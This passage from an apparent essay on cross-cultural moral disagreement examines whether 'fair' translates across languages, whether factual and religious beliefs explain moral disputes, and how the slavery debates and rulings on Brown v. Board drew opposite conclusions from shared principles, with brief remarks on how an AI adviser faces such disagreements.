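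To check whether email use distorted the results, the original team looked only at hotels, where employees often write to foreign guests, and separately adjusted for how common email was in each country. According to Whitfeld, neither check changed the ranking much. In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues also found that countries with higher reporting rates scored higher in surveys of trust in other people and of moral concern beyond one's own group. The emails therefore seem to measure how people treat strangers, but they may measure willingness to take the initiative for a stranger more than honesty in general.

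How honest Chinese employees appeared clearly depended on the measure, since the same people scored 27 percent on one and 78 percent on the other. It is less clear whether counting recovered wallets would change China's rank. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that people anywhere are more likely to return a wallet when someone comes and asks for it. The Swiss rate of 76 percent counts only emails, so the recovery rate there might be well above 90 percent, and China could still rank below Switzerland, though by a much smaller margin. To find out, researchers would have to go back for the wallets in the other 39 countries too.

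## Evidence from language: can "fairness" be translated?

People who speak different languages can mean different things by "lie," and linguists disagree about whether the same is true of "fair." In *English* (2006), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that "fair" expresses an idea peculiar to English-speaking cultures and has no exact equivalent in any other language. If she is right, researchers who survey people in London and Paris about how much they value fairness may be asking two different questions, however carefully they translate the survey.

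Wierzbicka is a native speaker of Polish who moved to Australia. Her bilingual daughters used to protest *to nie fair*, putting the English word into a Polish sentence because they knew no Polish word for it. She found the complaint alien and, within a family, hurtful. She also points out how often English speakers use the word. In a large collection of spoken British English, "fair" occurred 101 times per million words, compared with 33 for "just."

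### A definition in simple words

It's hard to define "fair" without going in a circle. The legal scholar George Fletcher, who also considers the word almost untranslatable, wrote that fairness means playing by rules that are fair to both sides. Wierzbicka tries to avoid such circles by defining words with only about sixty simple meanings, such as "good," "bad," "want," "do," "people" and "because." She follows the philosopher Leibniz, who argued that explanations have to stop somewhere, so people must understand some ideas without a definition. She and her colleague Cliff Goddard have compared many languages and believe that every language can express these meanings and combine them in the same ways. If so, a definition that uses only these meanings should translate into any language, and native speakers can check whether it fits how they use the word.

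Suppose A gets $60 of the $120 bonus and says, "That's not fair." On Wierzbicka's definition, A means that the manager did something bad, and that other people would say so too because they share a view of how people who want to do things together can act. They think that some ways of acting are ruled out because they would be bad for the people involved, and that everyone can expect nobody to act in those ways. A is saying that the manager did, so other people can tell the manager, "You can't do things like this." Someone who says "That's fair" makes the same assumptions but denies that the manager did anything bad.

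This definition doesn't mention equal shares. Wierzbicka thinks many English speakers would define fairness as equal treatment but use the word more broadly. For example, an only child can describe her father as strict but fair, even though he has no other children to treat equally. English speakers also distinguish "fair" from "just." They might call a king just and a teacher fair, but would rarely do the reverse. Wierzbicka thinks this is because justice depends on people who have power over others, while fairness depends on rules that bind everyone involved, including the teacher.

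Wierzbicka also chose not to specify the rules in the definition. B's defenders could accept it in full and still reply that people who work together can't ignore a colleague's sick parent. So even a perfect translation of "fair" would convey only the concept, and people in two countries could still have different conceptions of it.

Wierzbicka relies heavily on her own judgment about which phrases sound natural. In Language Log's *No word for fair?* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman calls her scholarship serious but wishes for a way to make such arguments more testable.

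### The nearest words in German, French and Chinese

The usual German word for "fair" is *gerecht*, which can also mean "just" or "equitable." German has also borrowed the English word, so a German can complain that something is *nicht fair*. Having both words is useful for translating the name of Rawls's theory, "justice as fairness," which becomes *Gerechtigkeit als Fairness*.

French speakers mostly use *juste* for "fair." When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what is not *juste*, they mentioned cheating in games and giving one person a bigger piece of cake than another, but also lying, stealing and breaking things. An English-speaking child would probably call stealing wrong, not unfair. Wierzbicka adds that French speakers can't use *juste* to describe a fair head of department. That seems too strong, since the common French phrase *sévère mais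 juste* means almost exactly "strict but fair."

Chinese divides the uses of "fair" among several words, a comparison Wierzbicka doesn't make. A Chinese child whose brother gets more cake can complain that it isn't *gōngpíng*, a word whose two characters mean roughly "public" and "level." The usual term for fair competition also contains *gōngpíng*. But people often describe a fair price as *gōngdao*, and lawyers use *gōngzhèng*, which is closer to "impartial" or "just," for fair comment. Chinese translators of Rawls can use *zhèngyì* for justice and *gōngpíng* for fairness, without borrowing an English word. *Gōngpíng* is narrower than "fair" in some respects, but it is an everyday word that speakers distinguish from justice, which makes the idea of fairness look less peculiar to English.

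### How a translation can pass a test and still mislead

Survey researchers often check their translations with back-translation:

1. One translator puts the English question into French.
2. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, puts the French version back into English.
3. The researchers compare the two English versions.
4. If the meaning has changed, they revise the French and repeat the process.

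Back-translation catches many mistakes. Liberman's readers discussed an early Swedish translation of an article by Rawls that rendered "justice as fairness" as *rättvisa som rent spel*. This translates back into English as "justice as clean play," which would alert a researcher to a problem. The Swedish translator of Rawls's book instead chose a phrase that means "justice as reasonableness."

However, the result depends on the second translator. One Swedish reader insisted that *rättvis* means exactly "fair." Liberman pointed out that, if so, the book's version would translate back into English as "fairness as reasonableness," which misses Rawls's point. A skilled translator might also hide a problem by guessing the original English question.

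A translation can even pass a back-translation check when the two words cover different situations. "That's not fair" becomes *ce n'est pas juste*, and a second translator will probably turn this back into "That's not fair." But Piaget's children would also have said *pas juste* about a theft. Back-translation doesn't test which acts people would apply the words to. Even Schwartz, when he checked that his items meant nearly the same everywhere, looked only at how people's ratings of them were related.

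The difference matters most when a question is abstract. A French respondent might rate being *juste* as very important partly because she hates lying, while an English respondent rating fairness might think only of cheating and favoritism. If the researchers instead ask both whether $60 each is a good way to divide the bonus, neither has to think about lying or theft. An AI developer who translates "be fair" into French faces the same problem, since the French instruction may seem to cover honesty as well.

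### Comparing vocabularies by computer

Researchers can also compare how people use words in large collections of text. A computer program places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so "aunt" is near "uncle." The researchers then check whether a word's translation has the same neighbors in another language. If "fair" were close to "reasonable" in English while *juste* was closer to the French word for "exact," the two would align poorly, even if every dictionary listed them as translations of each other.

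*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Words for numbers, quantities and family relationships matched most closely across languages, while words for common actions, natural kinds and manufactured objects varied more in meaning. Word meanings also tended to match more closely between languages whose speakers had similar cultures.

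Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that abstract meanings varied more between languages than concrete ones did. They used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and essays written for English tests by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. Because the essays were in English, the result also suggests that people carry some of the associations of their first language into a second.

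Fairness is abstract, so these results give some reason to expect its translations to match less well than those of "table." But they are averages over many words and don't measure how much the meaning of "fair" varies. Even a measurement of "fair" alone would be hard to interpret, because the English word has several unrelated senses. Liberman found that 24 of 100 random uses in conversation transcripts had nothing to do with fairness, as in "World's Fair" or "a fair amount of trouble." A program that mixed these senses would find a difference between "fair" and *gerecht* even if English and German speakers had identical ideas about fairness.

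### Having the idea without the word

People can have an idea without having a single word for it. The journalist James Surowiecki made this point about *Schadenfreude*, the German word for pleasure in other people's misfortunes. English has no native word for this pleasure, but English speakers still feel it. Wierzbicka's own theory supports a similar reply. If every language has her sixty simple meanings, then speakers of every language can express fairness, although they may need several sentences.

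Borrowing the word "fair" is ambiguous evidence that a language lacks an equivalent. Her daughters borrowed it because they felt that Polish lacked something. But a Slovenian reader of Liberman's post said that Slovenian already has a word, *pošten*, that corresponds almost exactly to "fair," and that children shout *To ni fer!* ("That's not fair!") anyway. He thinks children prefer the English word because it is shorter and sounds less stilted.

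People also react to unequal treatment whether or not their language has an exact equivalent of "fair." In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. People in many countries still turn down low offers. The economist Bart Wilson, who was impressed by Wierzbicka's argument, replied that the average offer varies across cultures, from 26 to 48 percent of the money. But he also reported that the average within the United States ranges from 28 to 44 percent depending on the procedure. Liberman had seen no believable evidence that language caused any of the variation. Children in Germany, Kenya and Namibia also divided rewards in different ways, but they could have learned this from how adults share rather than from a word.

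These experiments don't refute Wierzbicka, who makes no claim about the ultimatum game. Someone might reject a low offer because it is insulting or greedy, without having the idea of rules that people accept when they do things together. She illustrates the difference with a story from Australia. An Aboriginal woman named Ann asks her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon because her daughter has been sick and she needs food. Janet refuses because everyone has to shop in the morning and others would want the same favor, but she gives Ann some of her own bread. Ann regards Janet as a sister and thinks Janet has let her down.

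Wierzbicka concludes that Ann's culture has no concept of fairness. The story is weak evidence for that, because Ann may understand that the rule applies to everyone and still think a sister should make an exception for a sick child. Many English speakers, who do have the concept, would also put a friend before a rule.

### Do people who mean different things disagree?

If "fair" and *juste* do differ in meaning, an English manager who calls $60 each fair and a French manager who says it isn't *juste* might not be contradicting each other. Philosophers have discussed this problem using Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. In the version in Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat* (2024), people on two worlds use "right" and "wrong" in very similar ways. They use the words to reason about people's well-being, and they usually try to do what they call right.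 But morality is mainly about consequences on one world and mainly about duties on the other. A visitor from the first world says it is often right to lie to make people happy, and her host says it never is.

Some philosophers think that a moral word refers to whatever feature of the world regulates how people use it, roughly as "water" refers to the stuff in rivers. On that theory, the visitor and her host are talking about different features, and both could be correct. Horgan and Timmons find it obvious that the two disagree. They conclude that "right" means the same thing on both worlds, so the theory is wrong. A similar argument would suggest that "fair" and *juste* mean the same thing whenever two managers seem to disagree about a bonus.

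Not everyone shares this intuition. Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the story leaves out too much and becomes less convincing once someone fills in the details. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, discusses critics who accept that the two peoples don't really disagree.

Elliott and Isserow think the visitor and her host probably disagree, but deny that this requires a shared meaning. They think disagreement depends on whether the two people's attitudes conflict. They point out that the intuition depends on how similar the two moralities are. If the people on the second world called an action "right" only when it involved vigorous exercise, we would think they were talking about fitness.

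In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) explain how people can disagree even when they use a word differently. Suppose two cooks taste the same chili. One says it is spicy and the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each is correct by their own standard of spiciness. But once everyone in the kitchen calls the chili spicy, nobody will add more spice. The cooks are arguing about which standard to use, and therefore about what to do with the chili. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, meaning a dispute, often unspoken, about how people should use a word.

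Their more serious example is whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker uses the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish. The other uses a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant bodily function. Each may be right by their own definition, but they still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners, and more facts about waterboarding may not settle that. An AI system that answers just yes or no has taken a side in this disagreement.

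Plunkett and Sundell don't claim that every moral argument is like this. Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that a dispute about values need not involve negotiating over words, and that negotiating over words isn't enough to create a dispute about values. The first point seems clearly right, because people can define "fair" identically and still want to split the bonus differently. Two geographers arguing about whether Missouri is in the Midwest illustrate the second, since they may be negotiating over a word and care only about how to draw their map.

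In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast accepts that some disputes about values are of this kind, but thinks that value words also have a minimal core meaning that speakers share, mainly because people need to coordinate their behavior. Like the shared core in the bonus example, this meaning might not settle how much A should get.

As with the quarrel over "equity," the two managers can find out whether they really disagree by saying how many dollars of the bonus they would give each person. A developer could test an AI system the same way by asking it in several languages to divide the bonus fairly and comparing the amounts.

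## Evidence on factual and religious beliefs as the source of moral disagreement

Two managers who mean the same thing by "fair" can still propose different bonuses because only one of them has heard that a worker's machine was broken that week. They may have no moral disagreement. Some philosophers think most moral disputes likewise come from different beliefs about the facts. Richard Boyd wrote in 1988 that agreement on nonmoral issues "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about the moral questions that ordinarily arise. *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (Smyth, 2019) quotes several other philosophers who make similar claims.

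Boyd is a moral realist: he thinks moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Realists have a special reason to trace moral disagreement to disagreement about facts, since they need to explain why people have reached such different answers. The idea matters to others too, because if Boyd is right, an AI system told to be fair could settle many disputes by finding out what happened.

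### What it meant to lend money

The psychologist Karl Duncker made an early case for this view in 1939. Ragsdale describes Duncker's best-known example in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*. People in biblical times considered it a sin to charge interest on a loan, but most people today accept the practice. Duncker denied that moral principles had changed. People used to borrow because they were desperate, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, people borrow to make a profit, so it seems reasonable for the lender to get a share. Duncker concluded that there were "two different meanings of money-lending," which people judged differently.

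Solomon Asch developed the idea of situational meaning in 1952. He used the term for the features of a situation that people respond to, and he suggested that people who see the same meaning will make the same judgment. He pointed out that to prove a basic moral disagreement, a researcher has to show that people judge the same situation differently, not just the same outward act.

Duncker's explanation of interest is persuasive, but it doesn't cover every dispute about lending. Two people today can agree that a borrower is desperate and that the lender will profit, yet disagree about whether a very high interest rate is wrong. A defender of Duncker could reply that the loan must mean something different to each of them. But if every difference in judgment counts as proof of a difference in meaning, no evidence could count against the theory.

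### Brandt's search among the Hopi

For *Hopi Ethics* (1954), the philosopher Richard Brandt interviewed Hopi people in Arizona about their moral views and looked for differences between their views and those of white Americans that factual beliefs couldn't explain. He thought he had found one in the treatment of animals. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Brandt's informants didn't consider this seriously wrong.

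The Hopi might have held this attitude because they believed, for example, that birds feel no pain or that animals that suffer are rewarded in an afterlife. Brandt asked about such beliefs and didn't find them. If anything, the Hopi seemed to think of animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had a basic difference in attitude.

Both sides of the debate can use Brandt's work. He accepted Duncker's demand that researchers rule out differences in meaning before they call a disagreement basic, and he had to search for a case that met it. His case is also inconclusive, because he could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams criticized his study, and according to Smyth, she emphasizes that cultures aren't unified, clearly definable units. Smyth replies that this matters little, because a disagreement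 between individuals raises the same problem as one between cultures. Smyth seems right, since if one person sees nothing wrong with hurting a bird and another is horrified, the problem is the same however many of their neighbors agree with them.

### Asking people to suppose the opposite

A more direct test of a factual explanation is to ask people to judge the same act under different factual assumptions. The psychologist Cecilia Wainryb did this in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991). She asked children, teenagers and young adults about acts such as a father spanking his son for misbehaving. Some thought spanking teaches children to behave, and others thought it doesn't. Each person judged the act according to their own belief, then judged it again supposing the opposite belief was true.

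Most people changed their judgment of spanking when they changed their assumption about whether it teaches the child anything. Those who had approved of it tended to disapprove if it taught the child nothing, and vice versa. They seem to have shared the view that a parent shouldn't hurt a child for no purpose. In a later study, Wainryb found that people were more tolerant of other cultures' practices when they rested on different factual beliefs than when they rested on different moral beliefs.

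In *Judging Social Issues* (1991), Elliot Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb compared high school and college students' judgments about killing and rape with their judgments about abortion, homosexuality and pornography. Nearly all the students condemned killing and rape, but they divided over the other issues. Their answers tended to follow their assumptions about the world, such as when a human life begins. Turiel and his colleagues call such beliefs informational assumptions.

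These studies are good evidence that factual beliefs can affect moral judgments. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, partly because Wainryb chose acts whose effects people dispute. A participant who hears "suppose spanking doesn't work" can also guess what the researcher wants to know. Outside an interview, she might find another reason to approve of spanking.

### Different assumptions about who is vulnerable

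*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to American politics. It argues that everyone's morality is about harm and that people disagree about who is especially vulnerable to it. It treats these assumptions about vulnerability as one kind of informational assumption. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, holds instead that liberals care mainly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also care a great deal about loyalty, authority and purity.

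*Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, an earlier version of the paper by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, reports a study in which 381 Americans rated 20 targets, including babies, dogs, corporations and God. Participants rated how vulnerable each target was to harm, mistreatment and victimization, and how wrong it would be to hurt it. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived vulnerability went with a rise of about half a standard deviation in moral concern (standardized coefficient .48). The researchers found no clear difference in this link between liberals and conservatives.

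In the next study, 400 Americans judged six scenarios. The researchers expected liberals to condemn three more strongly, such as a florist refusing to work with a gay couple, and conservatives to condemn the other three more strongly, such as students burning an American flag. The table shows how well political views and assumptions of vulnerability predicted these judgments.

| Measure | Scenarios that liberals condemn more | Scenarios that conservatives condemn more |
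|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for conservatism alone | -.47 | .39 |
| Coefficient for conservatism after adding vulnerability | -.29 | .26 |
| Coefficient for vulnerability | .51 | .41 |
| Variation explained by conservatism alone | 31% | 21% |
| Extra variation explained by vulnerability | 11% | 10% |

The coefficients for conservatism fell by a third or slightly more once the researchers took assumptions about who is vulnerable into account. They should have fallen to about zero if liberals and conservatives disagreed only about who is vulnerable. Some of what remains may be measurement error, but the results suggest that these assumptions explain part of the disagreement and leave much of it unexplained. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values Depends on the Target Group* also found that conservatives still put more weight than liberals on loyalty, authority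 and purity when the questions specified a politically moderate group.

Liberals and conservatives also partly agree about who is vulnerable. Jake Womick says in Dolan's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (2026) that even people on the far right rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs, though they saw a much smaller gap than people on the far left did. This is more agreement than the University at Buffalo (2026) suggests when it reports that conservatives see minorities, powerful people, the environment and religious symbols as equally vulnerable.

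To test whether these assumptions cause moral judgments, the researchers had 506 people read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. According to Dolan, participants who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged his refusal less harshly, while those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more harshly. The experiment shows that thinking about someone's vulnerability can change a moral judgment, but not that participants learned or corrected a fact. They may only have felt more sympathy for whomever they had just written about.

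### Facts that already contain a moral judgment

The wording of the survey questions is also a problem, because calling something vulnerable to "mistreatment" partly means that some ways of treating it would be wrong. A conservative who rates the flag as vulnerable to mistreatment may therefore be expressing the view that nobody should burn it, in which case the rating can't explain the view. Womick and colleagues criticize moral foundations theory for using moral judgments to explain moral judgments, but their own measure is partly open to the same objection.

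One study tested whether people literally see sacred objects as capable of being harmed. On a scale from 1 to 5, 396 Americans rated how alive various things were. A baby and a child averaged 4.86, the flag and the Bible 1.40, and a frying pan and a block of concrete 1.06. Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible as more alive than liberals did, but this difference accounted for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing them as vulnerable. Most of the link must come from something else, which could well include moral attitudes.

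Smyth argues that the same problem affects many factual explanations. Ragsdale, for example, applies Duncker's theory to abortion by pointing out that opponents usually believe the fetus is fully human and supporters usually deny it. But both sides can know exactly how a fetus develops and still disagree about whether it is a person, because calling something a person partly means saying how others should treat it. Smyth calls such concepts covertly moral.

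His historical example is Peter the Venerable, a 12th-century French abbot who doubted whether Jews were human. Peter condemned Jews because they denied that Jesus was the son of God, not because he was mistaken about their biology. He addressed his argument to them, so he can't have thought that they lacked human intelligence. His one relevant nonmoral belief, that Jews denied Jesus's divinity, was true, so correcting his facts wouldn't have helped.

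Even a purely factual belief may not be a person's real reason for a moral view. Smyth imagines someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. If he learned that they don't, he would probably still want them dead, because he finds them disgusting. Smyth thinks the debate over whether executions deter murder is similar. He suggests that people on each side ask themselves whether they would change their minds about the death penalty if the other side were right about deterrence. He expects that most wouldn't, and cites research that attributes support for the death penalty largely to a desire for retribution.

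To show how much this could matter, Smyth supposes that 75 percent of moral beliefs come mainly from gut feeling. If two people disagree, the chance that both are relying on gut feeling is then .75 × .75, or about 56 percent, and the chance that both are relying on facts is .25 × .25, or about 6 percent. He concludes that only this 6 percent of disagreements would definitely have a factual explanation. The 75 percent figure is only an illustration, and the calculation treats the two people's reasons as unrelated. In the remaining 38 percent or so of cases, one person relies on facts and the other doesn't. Better information could end some of those disagreements too, if it changed the mind of the person relying on facts.

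Smyth asks the same kind of question about deterrence that Wainryb asked about spanking. He expects people to stick to their judgments, but she found that they mostly changed them. Both could be right, since people may feel more strongly about murderers than about methods of discipline. A factual explanation that works for one dispute therefore needs a separate test before anyone applies it to another.

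### Disagreements that may survive the facts

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that some moral disagreements would continue even among people who were well informed, impartial and thinking clearly. Their main example is the American South's culture of honor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which Doris co-wrote, describes an experiment by Nisbett and Cohen that fits Doris and Plakias's argument especially well. The researchers sent hundreds of employers a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money.

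In the 112 replies the researchers assessed, Southern employers were significantly more cooperative and sympathetic than Northern ones toward the man who had killed someone, but their responses to the car thief didn't differ. One Southern employer called the killing "just an unfortunate incident." All the employers who got this version had read the same account of the fight, and none stood to gain by excusing the killing. Doris and his coauthors find it hard to imagine which further facts would lead the two regions to agree.

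Employers may have had different factual beliefs, for example about what happens to a man who backs down. If he can expect years of further abuse, a fight looks more like self-defense than it does if everyone soon forgets the matter. The letter didn't settle which would happen. Doris and his coauthors could answer that some people would rather die than be dishonored, whatever the consequences, and that realists have to show that such people would change their minds. But the experiment doesn't show how many of the sympathetic employers felt that way.

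Other critics accept the conclusion but not the example. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser think that Northerners and Southerners differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult, which they don't count as a real moral disagreement. They prefer a study by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser of rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico. People in most such studies judge it worse to cause a harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing. The rural Mayans saw no moral difference, although urban Mayans nearby did. The researchers found that the rural participants still recognized that an action plays a larger part in causing the harm. This makes the study a better case than the letters, because the two groups' moral disagreement can't be explained by a disagreement about that fact.

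Doris and his coauthors also cite a study of ten societies by Clark Barrett and colleagues. In both Western societies and some of the eight small-scale ones, people judged an act very differently depending on whether it was intentional. In other small-scale societies, intention made little or no difference, which is similar to the Mopan view that an honest mistake can be a lie.

Realists can also reply, as Fitzpatrick argues in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, that people absorb their group's norms automatically and rarely examine them, but might agree if they tried to make their intuitions consistent with the rest of their beliefs. Smyth answers that this standard is too demanding, because hardly anyone came to oppose slavery that way, and discounting unexamined beliefs would rule out most people's best moral beliefs.

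The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) says it is premature to estimate confidently how much disagreement would survive ideal conditions, since philosophers don't agree on what those conditions are. They dispute, for instance, whether emotion distorts or improves moral judgment. How much would survive matters more to realists than to someone who has to give advice now, who needs to know whether information people could actually get would end a dispute.

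### The widow who eats fish

Religious beliefs are the hardest case for factual explanations of moral disagreement. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked people in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India, about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. Brahmans there considered this a serious wrong. Americans would probably see it as her own business, so the two groups seem to disagree about whether a food rule can be a moral rule. Shweder concluded that morality in some cultures extends well beyond harm and rights to duties of status and purity.

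Turiel and his colleagues pointed to the Brahmans' beliefs about what happens when a widow eats fish. The Brahmans believed that fish is a "hot" food that arouses sexual desire. They also believed that a widow should spend her life seeking to rejoin her husband's soul, and that if she eats fish she may be tempted into sex, offend his spirit and suffer greatly. An American who shared these beliefs might also think she shouldn't eat fish. On this account, both groups condemn acts that hurt people but disagree about whether the dead can be hurt.

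This explanation accounts for much of the apparent disagreement, but the belief that dead spouses can suffer doesn't explain why widowers face no comparable ban. That difference seems to depend on a further view about what wives owe their husbands. The belief about hot foods might also have developed to justify the restriction, in which case the rule came before the supposed fact, as with the man who hates cockroaches.

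It is also unclear whether belief in the husband's spirit is factual in the ordinary sense. In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief*, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) argues that many religious beliefs respond less to evidence than beliefs about, say, where people left their keys, and that they guide behavior mainly in certain settings. Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues (2013) found that children and adults tended to think only one person could be right when two people disagreed about a fact, but that both could be right when they disagreed about a preference. Their answers about religious disagreements fell in between.

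Some believers hold their religious beliefs as plain facts, and some change them. But nobody can check whether a husband's spirit has taken offense, and a believer may consider it disloyal to ask. Tracing a dispute to religious belief therefore explains why two people disagree but doesn't give either of them a way to settle it. Believers who accept the same doctrine can also draw opposite conclusions from it.

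### Advice before the facts are settled

Suppose a manager who believes in pay for output has to pay the $120 bonus on Friday, but the maintenance log won't arrive until Monday. If B's machine worked all week, A should get $90 and B $30. If it was broken for half the week, B would presumably have made 60 units instead of 30, and the manager might think it fair to pay A $72 and B $48. Either way, A gets at least $72 and B at least $30, so the manager can pay those amounts on Friday and hold back the other $18 until Monday.

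A manager who believes in equal shares has no reason to wait for the log, because it makes no difference to him. An AI system advising the two managers could find out whether the log matters to each of them by asking what they would pay if the machine had been broken and if it hadn't. If a manager gives the same answer in both cases, more evidence about the machine won't change it.

The system would also have to describe the people involved carefully. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of Womick's coauthors, suggests in The Buffalo News that messages highlighting someone's vulnerability could meaningfully change how people judge an issue. She means this as a way to reduce political conflict. But a system that described B's sick parent in detail and mentioned A's work only briefly could push the manager toward one split without stating anything false.

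Disagreements over religious beliefs often can't be settled by waiting for more evidence. Suppose a Hindu widow's doctor wants her to eat more protein, and she asks an AI system to plan her meals. If she keeps the rule against fish, the system can suggest other foods she accepts without taking a position on what her husband's spirit wants. But suppose her son asks for the meal plan and wants no fish in it, while she would like to eat some. No menu satisfies them both, and the system can't delay the plan until someone finds out what the spirit wants. It has to make a moral decision about whose belief should govern what she eats.

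## Cases from single traditions: one principle, opposite conclusions

The widow who wants fish and the son who wants her to avoid it share a family and a religion, so cultural distance can't explain why they disagree. When researchers compare Turkey with Britain, language, institutions and history all differ. Most of those differences are absent when two Baptist ministers argue over the same verse in the same language, or two judges cite the same precedent. Their disagreement has to arise between the shared principle and the conclusion, and because they write their arguments down, readers can look for the step where their reasoning diverges.

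A few such cases can't show how common this is. People who share a text may still differ in region, upbringing and interests, and the arguments they publish may not be their real reasons.

### American Protestants and slavery

Before the Civil War, American Protestants on both sides of the slavery question treated the Bible as their highest authority and accepted its command to love one's neighbor as oneself. In *Battle for the Bible*, Noll (2006) describes a public debate in Cincinnati in 1845 that lasted eight hours a day for four days. Nathan Rice argued that the Bible pointed toward a voluntary end to slavery but never called slavery evil in itself. Jonathan Blanchard, an abolitionist, kept returning to the Bible's general principles of justice, while Rice confounded him with arguments about particular verses.

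A Virginia pastor set out the proslavery argument in detail in 1841. Stringfellow, in *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An act is a sin only if the Bible shows it to be one.
2. In Leviticus 25, God let the Israelites buy slaves from neighboring nations and leave them to their children.
3. The apostles told slaves to obey their masters and did not tell Christian masters to free them.
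4. God would not permit something sinful in itself, so owning slaves is not a sin.

Stringfellow also answered abolitionists who appealed to love of neighbor. The law in Leviticus contains both that command and the permission to buy slaves, so he concluded that the two must be compatible. He added that if the command abolished slavery, it would also abolish every other inequality, including a husband's authority over his wife.

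The antislavery argument started from the Bible's commands. Barnes pointed out in *An Inquiry into the Scriptural Views of Slavery* (1846) that it tells employers to pay their workers, parents to raise their children in the faith and wives to follow their husbands. A slaveholder paid no wages and could sell a wife away from her husband, and the laws of slave states aimed to keep slaves from learning to read the Bible. Barnes concluded that slavery would soon end if people followed these commands.

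Stringfellow and Barnes disagreed about how to read a general command alongside a specific permission. Stringfellow reasoned that because the Bible permitted slavery, the command to love one's neighbor could not forbid it, while Barnes judged slavery by that command. Francis Wayland, a Baptist minister and president of Brown University, gave a reason for reading the Bible as Barnes did. He thought God had revealed his will gradually, so a permission given to the ancient Israelites need not apply to anyone else.

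Wayland made this case in letters to Richard Fuller, a Baptist minister in South Carolina who condemned the abuse of slaves but not slavery itself. Kristofer Roberts writes in *Scripture in the Public Forum* that both men accepted the Bible as "a perfect rule of duty." They addressed each other as "My Dear Brother" and argued politely, but neither persuaded the other.

Some opponents of slavery accepted that God had allowed a form of slavery but denied that he had allowed the American form. James Pendleton, a Baptist preacher in Kentucky, noted that Abraham armed his slaves and was prepared to make one of them his heir. Others pointed out that the law of Moses required a master who knocked out a slave's tooth to free him. The scholar Tayler Lewis argued that the permission covered only "heathens," and that after Jesus offered salvation to everyone, nobody was in that category. He asked why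 owners who took the Bible so seriously didn't free slaves who became Christians.

This argument should have appealed to people who wanted to follow the exact words of the text. Noll gives three reasons why it gained little support. Defenders of slavery lumped it with radical abolitionism, many white Americans would not accept that all races were one family, and the argument required people to know ancient history when they expected to open the Bible and understand it for themselves.

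### Two readings of equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws." In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools violated this guarantee. In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), it ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority and the dissenters each claimed to be following *Brown*.

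The National Park Service's *The Continuing Debate over the Meaning of the Brown v. Board* reproduces long passages from the opinions. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that *Brown* rejected segregation even where the schools were otherwise equal, and inferred that the wrong lay in separating children by race at all. A year after *Brown*, the Court ordered schools to admit students "on a racially nondiscriminatory basis." Roberts concluded that universities break the same rule when they favor some applicants because of their race, whatever their motives.

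Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, reasoned from the harm of segregation, which gave Black children an inferior education and marked them as a lower caste. On her reading, the Court in *Brown* wanted integrated schools that offered real equality of opportunity, and it later allowed officials to consider race to achieve this. She therefore saw universities that consider race in a limited way to reduce inequality as continuing what *Brown* began.

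Both justices also quoted Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented in 1896 when the Court upheld segregated railway cars. Harlan wrote, "Our Constitution is color-blind, and neither knows nor tolerates classes among citizens." Roberts quoted the whole sentence to support his reading. Sotomayor quoted only the words about classes when she described Harlan's vision.

The two parts of that sentence suggest two conceptions of equality. In one, the government treats people equally when it doesn't classify them by race. In the other, it treats them equally when it doesn't keep a racial group in an inferior position. Legal scholars call these anticlassification and antisubordination. Segregation violated both, because it classified children by race and kept Black people in an inferior position. The two conceptions conflict when a university classifies applicants by race to help a disadvantaged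 group.

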